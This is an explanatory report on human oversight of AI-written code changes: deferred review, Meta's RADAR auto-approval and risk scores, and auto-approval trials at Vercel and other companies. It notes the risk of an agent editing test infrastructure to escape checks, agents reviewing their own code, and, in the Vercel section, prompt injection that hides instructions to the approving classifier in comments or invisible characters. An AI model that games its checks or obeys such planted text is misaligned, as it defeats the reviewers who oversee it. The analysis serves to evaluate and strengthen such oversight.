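# Human oversight of AI-generated code changes: deferred review, rate limits and rollback, and the limits of review after the fact

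## What is deferred review, and how does it differ from approval before merge?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a piece of software. Most organisations do this before the merge, the step that adds the change to the shared codebase from which they build their releases. Under a rule of approval before merge, the change cannot merge until another person accepts it. Under deferred review, the change merges first and a person reads it afterwards, by which time it may well have reached users.

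Review before merge and review after it both predate AI coding tools. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), formal review began with Michael Fagan's 1976 paper on code inspections at IBM, and his procedure, which ran from planning to follow-up, took up to three percent of a project's total effort. Apache, a large open-source project, later used a lighter process called commit-then-review, in which developers added code first and collected reviews afterwards. Most projects have since switched to review-then-commit, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). After hearing complaints about slow reviews, mostly from senior engineers, the researchers asked developers whether they would accept a return to commit-then-review.

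The growth of AI-written code has renewed interest in deferred review. Review before merge used to keep pace because senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it, but coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run tests on their own) have ended that advantage (Osmani, *Agentic Code Review*, 2026). Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to GitHub's figures, reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026). Whether deferred review can replace approval before merge depends on whether a reviewer who looks late, or might not look at all, still catches the important problems.

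### One change, from draft to revert

Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent to fix a crash that happens when a customer opens an empty basket. The agent edits twelve lines in the function that adds up an order and submits them as a change, which is a proposed set of edits with a description and usually a note on how to test it. GitHub users call this a pull request, and engineers at Meta call it a diff.

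Next, a server builds the shop's software with the new lines and runs every automated test the programmers have written. All of them pass, and the empty basket no longer causes a crash. But the edit has also broken the total for orders that combine a gift card with a discount, and no test covers that combination.

A colleague then reviews the change and can comment on it, ask for a new version, accept it or refuse it. Some organisations let software approve changes that look harmless, which is called automatic approval. Once a person or a program has accepted the change, it merges, or "lands", as Meta calls it.

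Merged code can be released gradually. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends this because test environments never quite match the live service, so some defects will get through testing. In a canary release, a small part of the live traffic goes to the new version for a short trial, while the rest serves as a control group. In the example given, a version that fails 20% of the requests it handles receives 5% of traffic, so it fails 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of all requests, instead of the 20% that would fail in a full release. If the canary's error rate strays too far from the control's, software can halt the release and restore the old version without anyone reading the code.

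That comparison covers only the metrics someone chose. Google's engineers advise choosing a few, perhaps a dozen at most, and for a simple web service they prefer error codes and response times. Neither would catch the shop's broken total, which is wrong but plausible and causes no error or delay. Performance faults also typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour can pass a version that will be too slow at a busy one.

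A feature flag gives finer control. It is a switch in the code that turns a feature on or off while the program runs, so a team can merge and deploy code before any user encounters it. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes a team that turns on a new algorithm for a random 1% of users and compares them with the other 99%. A few flags stay in place for years as "kill switches" that operators use to shut off inessential features when the system is under strain. The shop could have put its new calculation behind a flag if someone had thought of it before the release.

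Suppose a customer complains a week later. That week is the detection lag, the time between releasing a faulty change and noticing the fault. The shop can now do a rollback, which returns the running system to an earlier version. It also needs a revert, a new change that undoes the faulty one in the codebase, or the next release will bring the wrong totals back. If the failure was serious enough for the shop to record and investigate, it counts as a production incident.

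### Where a person can stand

A person could have encountered the gift-card fault at four points on this route. Only approval before merge holds the change back when no reviewer responds.

| Place of the person | What the person can do | If nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before merge | Accept the change, ask for a new version or refuse it | The change waits |
| Rejection window | Stop the merge before a set delay runs out | The change merges |
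| Deferred review | Ask for a fix or a revert | The change stays in the codebase and goes on to users |
| Samples and alarms | Investigate a selected change or an alert | The change stays, and any fault runs on until software or a user's complaint stops it |

Approval before merge can come with strict rules about who must approve a change. At Google, according to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), an author who did not own the files being changed needed approval from at least one of their owners. Requiring approval makes changes wait in a queue. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) mentions thousands of pending reviews in some of Meta's large groups. Google also allowed some review to be deferred. An author could send a change to several reviewers, merge it as soon as one approved, provided the author or that reviewer was an owner, and address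 the others' comments in later changes.

A rejection window is a set delay between automatic approval and merge. Meta uses one, of configurable length, for changes from automated sources. During the delay, a person can keep a fault out of the codebase by rejecting the change, just as under approval before merge. But if the reviewer does not respond, perhaps because they are on holiday, the change merges, whereas under approval before merge it would wait. Unless the tool records who opened the change, nobody can tell afterwards whether a silent reviewer read and accepted it or never saw it.

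Phabricator, the tool in which Meta's engineers review code, has long had a separate workflow for deferred review, called audit. Phabricator's *Audit User Guide* describes it as a way to deploy code without waiting, "while still doing code review eventually". The tool gives each merged change a state, such as "Not Audited", "Approved" or "Concern Raised". A reviewer who spots the gift-card fault at this stage can raise a concern, but the faulty lines keep running until someone fixes or reverts them. Because the release does not depend on the audit, a change can remain "Not Audited" indefinitely with no visible consequence. Meta uses deferred review for some human-written changes and waives it for others that pass stricter checks.

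In the remaining place, the furthest from the code, people read a sample of the changes, or none, and otherwise wait for a monitor to raise an alarm. Sampling works for common faults but often misses rare ones. If one change in 200 is faulty and reviewers read 20 at random, the sample contains no faulty change about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90), and reviewers may not recognise a faulty change when the sample does contain one. Monitors don't depend on sampling, but they raise an alarm only when a fault causes a symptom. An access rule that lets too many people see customer records may cause none for months.

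### What review is for

Developers most readily name finding defects as the purpose of code review. But *What Are Code Reviews Even For?* (2026), by Brian Houck of DX, a company that measures developer productivity, cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects. Counting comments is a crude measure, since one comment about a wrong total matters more than many about spacing, but reviewers are clearly doing other things too. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) lists design alignment, security, knowledge transfer, ownership, maintainability and accountability. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) includes gatekeeping in its list, which means setting and keeping boundaries around the code and its design.

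Deferred review preserves shared knowledge better than it preserves the other benefits of review. An engineer can learn as much from a merged change as from an unmerged one, but learns it later. Phorge's *User Guide*, the manual for a successor to Phabricator, says that with early review, reviewers already know the code when it goes live and are better prepared to support it. If an AI-written change fails before its deferred review, there may be no one who has reasoned through it.

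Deferring review hurts agreement on design the most. A reviewer who thinks the whole approach is mistaken can easily say so before the merge. The Phorge developers observe that such advice is less attractive to adopt afterwards, and becomes harder to adopt as time passes. They add that authors answer criticism promptly when it blocks them and have much less reason to do so when it doesn't. The Phorge developers call their own recommendations "super biased" because they make review software. Their point about incentives applies to human authors, whereas an agent can rework a change as soon as someone passes the criticism on. But a design is still awkward to rework once other people's code depends on it.

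Deferred review can preserve only part of the accountability that approval before merge provides. It can record who read the change and what they thought of it, but the reviewer no longer shares in the decision to merge it. A late record may not be enough where an outside rule requires a person to make that decision. Meta keeps code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting, out of its automatic path, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

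The security of deferred review depends heavily on the detection lag. A reviewer can find a vulnerability just as well after the merge as before it, but attackers can exploit it from the day of release. Because deferred review happens after the merge, only the earlier checks can block code that someone has deliberately made harmful.

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks most of these purposes never belonged in review. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) proposes that teams agree on the design before they instruct an agent, spread knowledge by programming in pairs, and turn important architectural constraints into automated checks. People would then review only the exceptions: a fundamental change of architecture, a sensitive security boundary, or a change the team does not feel confident about. The article replies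 to Houck, who fears that companies will automate review away and lose everything it did besides catching bugs. Laycock shares that fear but disagrees about the solution. If a team does hold the earlier conversations, it loses little design agreement by deferring review. However, Laycock argues from experience and offers no measurements of teams that made the switch. A company that drops approval before merge because its reviewers are short of time may not have time for pairing either.

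### Rule-based and AI-generated bulk edits

Much machine-written code arrives as bulk edits, which are hundreds or thousands of similar changes across a codebase. Programs that make such edits, called codemods, existed long before language models. A rule-based codemod applies one fixed transformation everywhere, such as renaming the function "getPrice" to "fetchPrice" in 4,000 files. It always produces the same edit for the same file.

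A person can therefore review the rule instead of the edits. This is an indirect form of approval before merge, because someone has examined and accepted the rule that determines every change, even if nobody opens most of the files. Checking a sample of the edits also works well, because a mistake in the rule tends to recur. The method is less reliable for code that the rule's author did not foresee, such as a place where "getPrice" is part of a text message that another program reads.

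When a language model makes bulk edits, it writes each change afresh, and the result may differ with the surrounding code and from one run to the next. Fifty good edits make the next more likely to be good, but they don't determine what it will contain. Meta's rules, as Adams and colleagues describe them, follow this distinction. Once engineers have vetted a rule-based codemod, Meta can automatically approve all its changes without giving each one an AI review or a risk score. A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Every change written by a language model must pass both the AI review and the risk check.

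Meta's runbooks can make the distinction between deferred review and approval before merge less clear. A runbook is a stored prompt with instructions for an AI agent to make one type of change many times, such as removing code that no longer runs. Engineers write the prompt once, as they would a rule, but approving it does not determine what the agent will write in any particular file.

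## How does Meta merge AI-written changes without prior human approval?

In 2022, Meta's rule was that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" (Meta, 2022). Reviewers could keep up at the time. In early 2021, the median change spent only a few hours waiting for them. Adams and colleagues report that in one later year, the amount of code per human-submitted change grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Together, those figures imply about three times as much code to review per developer. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

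Meta uses RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a series of automated checks that lets some changes merge without a person's approval. A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. RADAR handles changes submitted by bots and by people separately, with a different human role in each case.

### Sorting by author and source

RADAR first sorts changes by who submitted them. If an engineer submits code under their own name, it takes the human path, even if an agent wrote all of it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that AI assistance blurs this boundary.

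RADAR then sorts bot changes by source. Rule-based codemods skip the later checks, but codemods that use a language model go through them, as do runbooks, which direct Meta's coding agent, RACER. Engineers give RACER well-defined tasks, such as removing dead code or moving code to a new framework. It makes each edit in an isolated environment and tries again if the build or the tests fail. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

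Both paths exclude open-source code, code in scope for financial audit, and code that needs additional reviews for other reasons. These fixed exclusions depend on where a change is made, so even a corrected spelling mistake in an audited system needs a person's approval before it merges. Open-source projects can still adopt automatic approval themselves. PyTorch, a machine-learning library that began at Meta, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

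### The Diff Risk Score

The next check uses Meta's Diff Risk Score, with thresholds expressed as percentiles. At P20, only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk qualify, and at P50 the safer half does.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains how Meta calculates the score. An earlier version used logistic regression, a formula that combines weighted facts about a change, such as the number of files, the author's experience and whether an earlier edit to the same file had caused an incident. The formula took no account of what the new code did, so it could flag a harmless comment because it was in a file linked to a past incident.

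The researchers then trained language models for the same task on the title, test plan and edited lines of past changes, labelling each change 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. A new change's risk score is the probability that the model assigns to the label 1. They tested the models on 181,052 changes from one organisation within Meta, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused incidents. The table shows how many of those 305 each method ranked among the riskiest changes.

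| Changes flagged as riskiest | Share of incident-causing changes among them, logistic regression | Same share, best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The score ranks changes by risk much better than chance, but it can't identify which individual changes will cause incidents. Even among the 5% that the language model rated riskiest, fewer than one change in 100 caused an incident. The half rated safer contained about 35 of the 305 incident-causing changes, and all 35 would have passed this check under a P50 threshold.

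The training data came from 2022 and early 2023, before agents wrote much of Meta's code. Abreu and colleagues warn that the models may get worse over time and need retraining. Meta has since developed the score further, but Adams and colleagues do not report how accurately it ranks machine-written changes.

Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when teams stop merging to avoid outages. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) compares the score with an older method in which experts listed the most dangerous parts of the codebase. On historical data, the experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of changes, including 38% of those that caused incidents. A risk model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 60.8% of those that caused incidents.

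In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta used such a model to hold back only 16% of changes, and engineers could still merge some of those by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes merged and incidents fell by 52%. Other things may also have changed between the two winters, but these figures give no sign that the looser freeze did harm. According to Meta, during a partner event in 2024 the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked.

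During those freezes, the score affected only when a change could merge. Peer review was still part of the normal process, so a wrong score could let a reviewed change merge at a bad time. RADAR uses the score to help determine whether anyone needs to review the change, so an error can help merge code that nobody has read.

### The AI reviewer

A language model then reads the edited code and sorts each part of the change into categories that Meta has defined as safe or risky. The safe ones include deleting dead code, adding comments, logging or tests, and reorganising code without changing its behaviour. The risk signals include logic errors, security vulnerabilities, possible slowdowns, large structural changes and code that would take a lot of effort to review. The model can accept a change only if it finds no risk signal and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

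The rule is strict as written, but its value depends on how many faults the model detects. The online shop's fix for the empty-basket crash, for example, is a defensive addition, which is one of Meta's safe categories. It would therefore pass unless the model detected that the same lines had also broken the total for orders with a gift card and a discount. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the AI reviewer accepts faulty code, or whether a confidence of 8 corresponds to any particular error rate.

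The paper also describes the acceptance rule in two ways. In one passage, every part of a change has to fall into a safe category. In another, the model may also accept a change to the program's behaviour if it judges the change correct and low-risk enough. The second version gives the model much more discretion, because it has to judge whether new behaviour is right.

Tests can catch faults that a reader misses, because they run the code. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta also uses language models to write tests on the fly and catch bugs before a change merges. A test that happened to combine a gift card with a discount would expose the shop's fault.

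### The path for bot changes

On the bot path, a change can merge without any human review. Meta tries to compensate by restricting which automated sources may use this path, and its rules are most detailed for runbooks.

A runbook can merge changes automatically only if, over the previous 60 days, it has had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers, and enough merged changes to judge its reliability. Two runbooks with identical instructions can therefore be treated differently if engineers have had to revert changes from one of them.

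A clean record is stronger evidence the more changes it covers, but Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number. If 0.2% of a runbook's changes cause incidents, about the average that Abreu and colleagues found, it has a 55% chance of merging 300 changes without an incident (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Requiring a clean record reliably excludes very bad runbooks, but it is much less effective at distinguishing an average runbook from an exceptionally safe one unless the runbook has merged thousands of changes.

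The risk threshold also depends on the runbook: runbooks on an approved list, which have strong safety records, qualify at P50, and others must meet P20. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, so that no single runbook floods the merge queue. A denylist permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

Meta also blocks any runbook with certain words in its name, such as "test", so that an agent can't alter test infrastructure without human oversight. This is sensible, because a bad edit to the tests could disable one of the few remaining checks on later changes. But the block relies on names, so some other rule would have to stop a runbook that edits tests without having any of those words in its name.

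Organisations within Meta can adjust the thresholds. One of them, which the paper calls OrgA, has effectively switched off the risk check for bot changes and relies directly on the AI reviewer. This is an exception to the general rule that a change written by a language model must pass both checks. However, the paper elsewhere gives OrgA's thresholds as P20 and P50, which isn't entirely consistent with this account.

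After a bot change passes, it enters the rejection window. Adams and colleagues don't report how long the window lasts or how many changes are rejected, so their results can't show whether people use it. Meta can also pause automation for a type of change that has caused an incident, though by then at least one bad change has got through.

### The path for changes submitted by people

The human path has two stages, which Meta calls Verification and Approval. A change that passes Verification can merge at once with deferred review. If it also meets the stricter criteria for Approval, it needs no review by a colleague before or after the merge.

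Verification starts with the author, who must have a suitable role, such as software engineer or data scientist, or have committed more than ten changes in the past year. Software engineering interns need at least 60 days at the company. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding when a service fails. The change must be finished, must not have been rejected before, and must have acceptable automated test results. Other filters exclude changes that involve certain files or phrases in the code. Finally, the change must pass AI review and meet the risk threshold, which is P5 by default.

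The author stays in control throughout and can still wait for a human reviewer after the software clears the change. The table compares the two paths.

| | Submitted by a bot | Submitted by a person |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta vets in advance | The codemod or runbook | The author's role and experience |
| Usual risk threshold | P20, or P50 for approved runbooks | P5 |
| AI review | Yes, except for rule-based codemods | Yes |
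| Daily cap | For each runbook | None |
| Chance for a person to intervene | Rejection window before the merge | The author before the merge, and a colleague afterwards unless Approval waives the review |

The human path's P5 threshold is surprisingly strict compared with P50 for approved runbooks, since every change on that path has an author who can answer for it. A likely reason is that a runbook does one narrow task with a known history, while an engineer might submit anything. However, it is unclear how strict the human path is in practice, because Adams and colleagues report that 26.31% of changes pass Verification, far more than the 5% expected from the default threshold. Many organisations may have loosened the default, or the percentage may count only changes that had already passed some of the filters.

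Approval is the step that removes the colleague's review altogether, but the paper describes its criteria only as "stricter", so outsiders can't tell what a change must satisfy to be exempt from that review.

### What Meta reports

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the paper and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its busiest it reviewed about 25,000 a day. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Both differences are far too large to be chance, according to the paper's statistical tests, but those tests can't explain why the groups differ.

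The paper gives revert and incident rates per reviewed change, not per merged change. Changes that never merge can't cause incidents, so including any of them lowers the rates. If every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be roughly 54% of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate roughly one thirty-first. Those would still be large differences, but some of the remaining 203,570 changes may have merged after human review, and the paper doesn't provide the counts needed to correct the rates. The paper also combines the bot and human paths, so the safety of either path alone is unknown.

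According to a footnote to the incident figure, experts examined all the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This could be important for the whole case against human review, because it might mean the experts thought a human reviewer would have caught none of the faults. If so, approval before merge would have prevented none of these incidents. But the words could also mean that no human reviewer did catch them, which is true of nearly every incident, because a fault that a reviewer catches before the merge doesn't normally reach users.

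Even on the first reading, the evidence would be weak. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, but if other changes cause incidents at about the 0.2% rate in the older data, one fiftieth of that rate would be only about 20 incidents among the 535,290 changes. Adams and colleagues also don't explain how the experts reached their verdict, for example whether they judged each change without knowing what went wrong later, as a reviewer would have.

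The paper reports a "reduction" of over 330% in the median time from submitting a change to closing it, but no time can fall by more than 100%. DX interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. If it instead means that the old time was 330% longer than the new one, the reduction would be about 77%. Either would be a big improvement. The paper also reports a clearer figure, a 35% fall in the median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review.

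Adams and colleagues also conclude that Meta could loosen the risk threshold from P25 to P50 without making the system less safe. After the switch, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. But the paper gives no approval rate from before the switch, and its revert and incident rates cover all 535,290 changes together, so readers can't compare safety before and after. Adams and colleagues note that other rules, or the models, may have changed at the same time.

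### How much of the safety comes from choosing safe changes

Meta sends changes through RADAR because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. The low incident rate therefore doesn't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues say that they did not assign changes at random and that their comparison is not a causal estimate.

An illustration from their own paper shows how strong this effect can be. They describe a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Imagine 100,000 changes, of which 200 cause incidents:

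- The riskiest 10,000 contain 120 of the incident-causing changes, a rate of 1.2%.
- The other 90,000 contain 80, a rate of about 0.089%.

The second group has 13.5 times fewer incidents per change (1.2 ÷ 0.089), even if the same people review both groups with the same care. Someone who sent those 90,000 changes to an automated reviewer and the other 10,000 to humans could report an incident rate 13.5 times lower for automation, even if the automated reviewer found no problems.

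The 60% figure is illustrative. In the published test, the best model caught 42.3% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes, which makes the unflagged changes only about 6.6 times safer than the flagged ones. A P50 threshold gives a similar ratio. The published figure for the riskier half is 88.5% of incident-causing changes, so 177 of the 200 in the 100,000 changes would fall in that half and 23 in the safer half, a ratio of 7.7.

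So the score alone probably doesn't account for a fiftyfold difference, at least at P50. Its contribution could be even smaller, because the changes outside RADAR include safe changes from sources that don't qualify, as well as the riskier half. If the changes outside RADAR resemble the average change, the factor falls from 7.7 to about 4.

However, Meta does not rely on the score alone to select safe changes. The exclusions keep out some sensitive code, the record requirement keeps out runbooks with recent incidents, and the AI reviewer favours edits that are unlikely to break anything, such as changes to comments and the removal of dead code. If these filters together made the selected changes another seven to twelve times safer, selection would explain the whole difference. That is plausible, but nobody has published the data to check it.

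Some of the difference may also come from the AI reviewer finding logic errors and refusing those changes, as a good human reviewer would. The incident rate can't distinguish this from refusing changes merely because they are large or complicated. Both make the accepted changes safer, but only finding errors shows that software can replace a reviewer's skill at finding faults.

Meta's researchers ran into a similar problem in their earlier work on the risk score. Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. Their explanation is that experienced engineers sense which changes are dangerous and arrange more review and testing for them, but some faults still get through. The researchers decided that they couldn't deploy a model that seemed to encourage developers to seek less review. The comparison between RADAR changes and other changes needs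 the same caution, because the dangerous code is again in the group that people review.

The comparison also favors RADAR more as it expands. In the example, the incident rate for all 100,000 changes is 0.2%. Once the safer half moves to automatic approval, the rate among the changes left for people rises to about 0.35% (177 in 50,000), even though the individual changes are no riskier and reviewers are just as careful. Adams and colleagues mention that as RADAR takes over the easy changes, the queue for the rest may also behave differently.

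Reverts are a weaker measure than incidents because someone has to notice a bad change before reverting it. Minor faults may go unnoticed for longer in changes that nobody reads, so less human review could lower the revert rate without lowering the number of faults. Adams and colleagues caution that engineers sometimes revert a change only as a precaution, and may fix a fault without a revert or a recorded incident. It can also be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several merged close together.

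Selecting changes by risk score would tend to produce the gap between the two results, one third for reverts and one fiftieth for incidents. Meta trained the score mainly to predict incidents, so choosing changes with low scores should reduce incidents more than reverts. The gap is only weak evidence of this effect, since edits such as deleting dead code might show the same pattern for other reasons.

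A low rate per change doesn't guarantee fewer incidents in total, either. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises figures from Meta's internal systems that Reuters obtained. Over a year, changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, major technical and security incidents by 40%, and the time employees spent fixing those incidents by 70%. If the first two figures cover the same systems, incidents per change fell by more than half even though total incidents rose. The figures don't establish that RADAR caused any of the increase, but they illustrate why a company that merges far more code should also report its total number of incidents.

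RADAR's record supports a narrower conclusion, that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause recorded incidents when they merge without prior human approval. That is valuable for a company with a review backlog, whether the low incident rate comes from how the changes are selected or from the AI reviewer. Adams and colleagues point out that the result may not carry over to companies with weaker tests or less gradual releases. The record also doesn't show how many faults human reviewers would have found in the same changes.

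A randomised trial could answer that. Meta would send a random half of the changes that passed all of RADAR's checks to a human reviewer before merging them. The company already runs randomised trials of code review. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomised more than 15,000 of the riskiest changes to test the effect of assigning an extra reviewer, but they measured reviewers' behaviour and risk scores, not incidents.

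The obstacle to such a trial is its size. Suppose that eligible changes cause one incident per 25,000 merges (one fiftieth of 0.2%) and that human review would halve that rate. By a standard calculation, the trial would need more than a million changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People would have to review a million low-risk changes, which is the work RADAR is supposed to spare them. A smaller trial could count faults instead of incidents, provided that experts examined a random sample from both groups without knowing which changes a person had reviewed.

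## What have other companies and AI laboratories done, and what did they measure?

Companies other than Meta also let software approve code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code the same agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations have clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and apply them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Several of the companies that have published their own results also sell AI products.

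### Vercel's trial

Vercel hosts websites and sells AI tools to developers. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published in April 2026, describes a trial of automatic approval in the company's largest codebase, which contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. Before the trial, changes took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. More than half of the human approvals had no written comment, and reviewers approved 18% of changes in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that mandatory review was "already theater". That goes too far, because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong may also approve a change without comment. There was usually little for reviewers to find, since engineers reverted only 1.7% of changes before the trial.

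Vercel had Google's Gemini model label each change high or low risk after reading its title, description and edited lines. Changes to authentication (how users prove who they are), payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high-risk, and a person must review them. Low-risk changes include styling, tests, documentation and features behind a flag that is off. Before labeling a change, the model must quote the lines that support its label, so that it relies on the code and not on the title. Regardless of the label, a person must review any change to 100 or more files or to files with designated owners.

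As Vercel describes it, the classifier rates how dangerous a type of change is and doesn't check whether the code is correct, so a restyled page with a bug would still qualify for automatic approval. The classifier also misses some dangerous changes. It labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes high-risk, and the rest low-risk. Some of those low-risk changes may be harmless, and the ownership rule protects some sensitive files, but the others can merge without anyone reading them.

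The trial had three phases. At first, the classifier labelled changes without affecting anything, while the team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. The classifier then posted its label and reasons on every change, and engineers could report mistakes. Finally, Vercel let it approve low-risk changes, although engineers could still ask a colleague to review them.

Vercel decided beforehand to end the trial if the revert rate passed 5.1%, if rollbacks passed 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against it. The first two limits were three times the normal rates. Setting limits in advance is good practice because it keeps a company from explaining away a bad result, but only a severe problem would have exceeded these two. If the revert limit had applied only to the unreviewed changes, Vercel would have had to revert 35 of them before stopping.

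Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that a person reviewed (0.39%). Vercel is right that skipping review "made no measurable difference", but with only two reverts in total, the trial could hardly have detected one. If review had no effect on reverts, both would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time (513/1,184 × 512/1,183). An exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the unreviewed revert rate to the reviewed rate runs from zero to about four, so unreviewed changes could be much safer than reviewed ones or about four times as likely to need a revert. Vercel would have needed about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%.

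The trial does give better evidence that unreviewed low-risk changes rarely need a revert. Vercel calculates an upper bound of 0.6% for their true revert rate, below the 1% safety threshold it had set, and that may be all the company needs to know. As at Meta, though, much of the safety probably comes from selecting low-risk changes, since engineers reverted only 0.2% of them, reviewed or not, compared with 1.7% of all changes before the trial.

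The reviewed and unreviewed changes also differed in ways that nobody controlled. After review became optional, engineers still had 43% of low-risk changes reviewed. If they asked for review when they felt unsure, the reviewed changes were riskier from the start, and the comparison makes skipping review look safer than it was. Vercel mentions that some teams prefer to review for collaboration and shared knowledge, so the groups may also reflect the habits of different teams. Assigning reviews at random would have removed this problem.

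Revert counts also omit problems that reviewers fixed before the merge. Vercel reports that reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk changes, and takes this as a sign that engineers agree with the classifier. The figure is also the best available evidence of what review was catching. If it covers all low-risk changes, reviewers objected about 11 times, and if it covers only the reviewed ones, about 5 times. At the same rate, they would have objected to between 6 and 14 of the 671 changes that nobody reviewed. Vercel reverted none of the 671, so the objections may have been minor, or the faults may have gone unnoticed. Unnoticed faults are hard to rule out because Vercel doesn't say how long it waited before counting reverts. The codebase gets about 400 changes a week, so the trial's changes could have accumulated in three or four weeks, and a fault that took two months to detect might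 not appear in the results.

The headline figure of 58% is hard to reconcile with these counts. The 671 unreviewed changes were 57% of the low-risk changes. High-risk changes still needed review, so the unreviewed share of all changes must have been below 57%. Either the 58% covers only low-risk changes or more engineers skipped review later.

One rollback during the trial followed an incident caused by a change to redirects in the middleware, the code that processes a request before the requested page does. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, and a person had then reviewed, approved and merged it. Vercel says the classifier caught the dangerous change and the human let it through. This gives the classifier too much credit, since it flags whole categories of change rather than specific faults. Vercel's figures on review quality cover 261 high-risk changes, and a reviewer who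 expected each one to cause an incident would nearly always have been wrong. Still, the system sent the right change to a person who then missed the problem, which is awkward for anyone who relies on human review as the final safeguard.

Reviewers appear to have done better overall once they had fewer changes to read. Their workload fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. Extra time may explain some of this increase, but reviewers had also begun to see the classifier's written warning on those changes, and a security warning could easily prompt a security comment. The share of changes that reviewers rubber-stamped barely changed, remaining at about 12%.

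The busiest period for merges also moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 in the evening, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. Vercel presents this as freedom from reviewers' schedules. It also means more code reaches users when fewer colleagues are at work to notice a fault and roll it back.

Attackers could manipulate an automatic approver by hiding instructions to its classifier in a code comment or in invisible characters, a technique called prompt injection. Vercel strips out invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors, and tests three kinds of attack each time it deploys the system. It admits that no defence is complete and cites research in which attackers got past twelve published defences at least 71% of the time. However, Vercel seems to underestimate the possible damage when it describes the worst case as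 the automatic approval of one low-risk change. A successful attacker would have made the classifier label a dangerous change low-risk, and only the ownership rule, the 100-file limit and the automated tests could then stop it.

### Intercom, Assembled, Rewind and Cloudflare

Other companies have published similar accounts. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes the system at Intercom, and Wang's *Code review bottlenecks* (2026) describes the one at Assembled. Both companies sell customer-support software. North's *Review is the bottleneck now* (2026) describes the system at Rewind, which sells data backups, and *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the one at Cloudflare, which sells network services and developer tools.

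| Account | Changes approved with no human reviewer | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Over 19% | Reverts of 0.53% for AI-written backend code and 5.39% for human-written |
| Wang (Assembled) | 43% of merges over three weeks | Reverts steady at 0.8% of changes |
| North (Rewind) | About 40% | No reverts or incidents from approved changes in the first two weeks |
| Cloudflare | Not given, since AI review supplements human review | Engineers overrode the AI on 0.6% of merge requests |

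Intercom's tenfold difference in reverts is between AI-written and human-written changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of automatic approval. AI-written changes that a person approved would count towards the lower rate. Agents now drive over 93% of Intercom's changes, so the human-written remainder is small and probably unusual, perhaps because engineers keep the awkward work for themselves. The 5.39% revert rate for human-written changes is also much higher than Vercel's 1.7% and Assembled's 0.8%.

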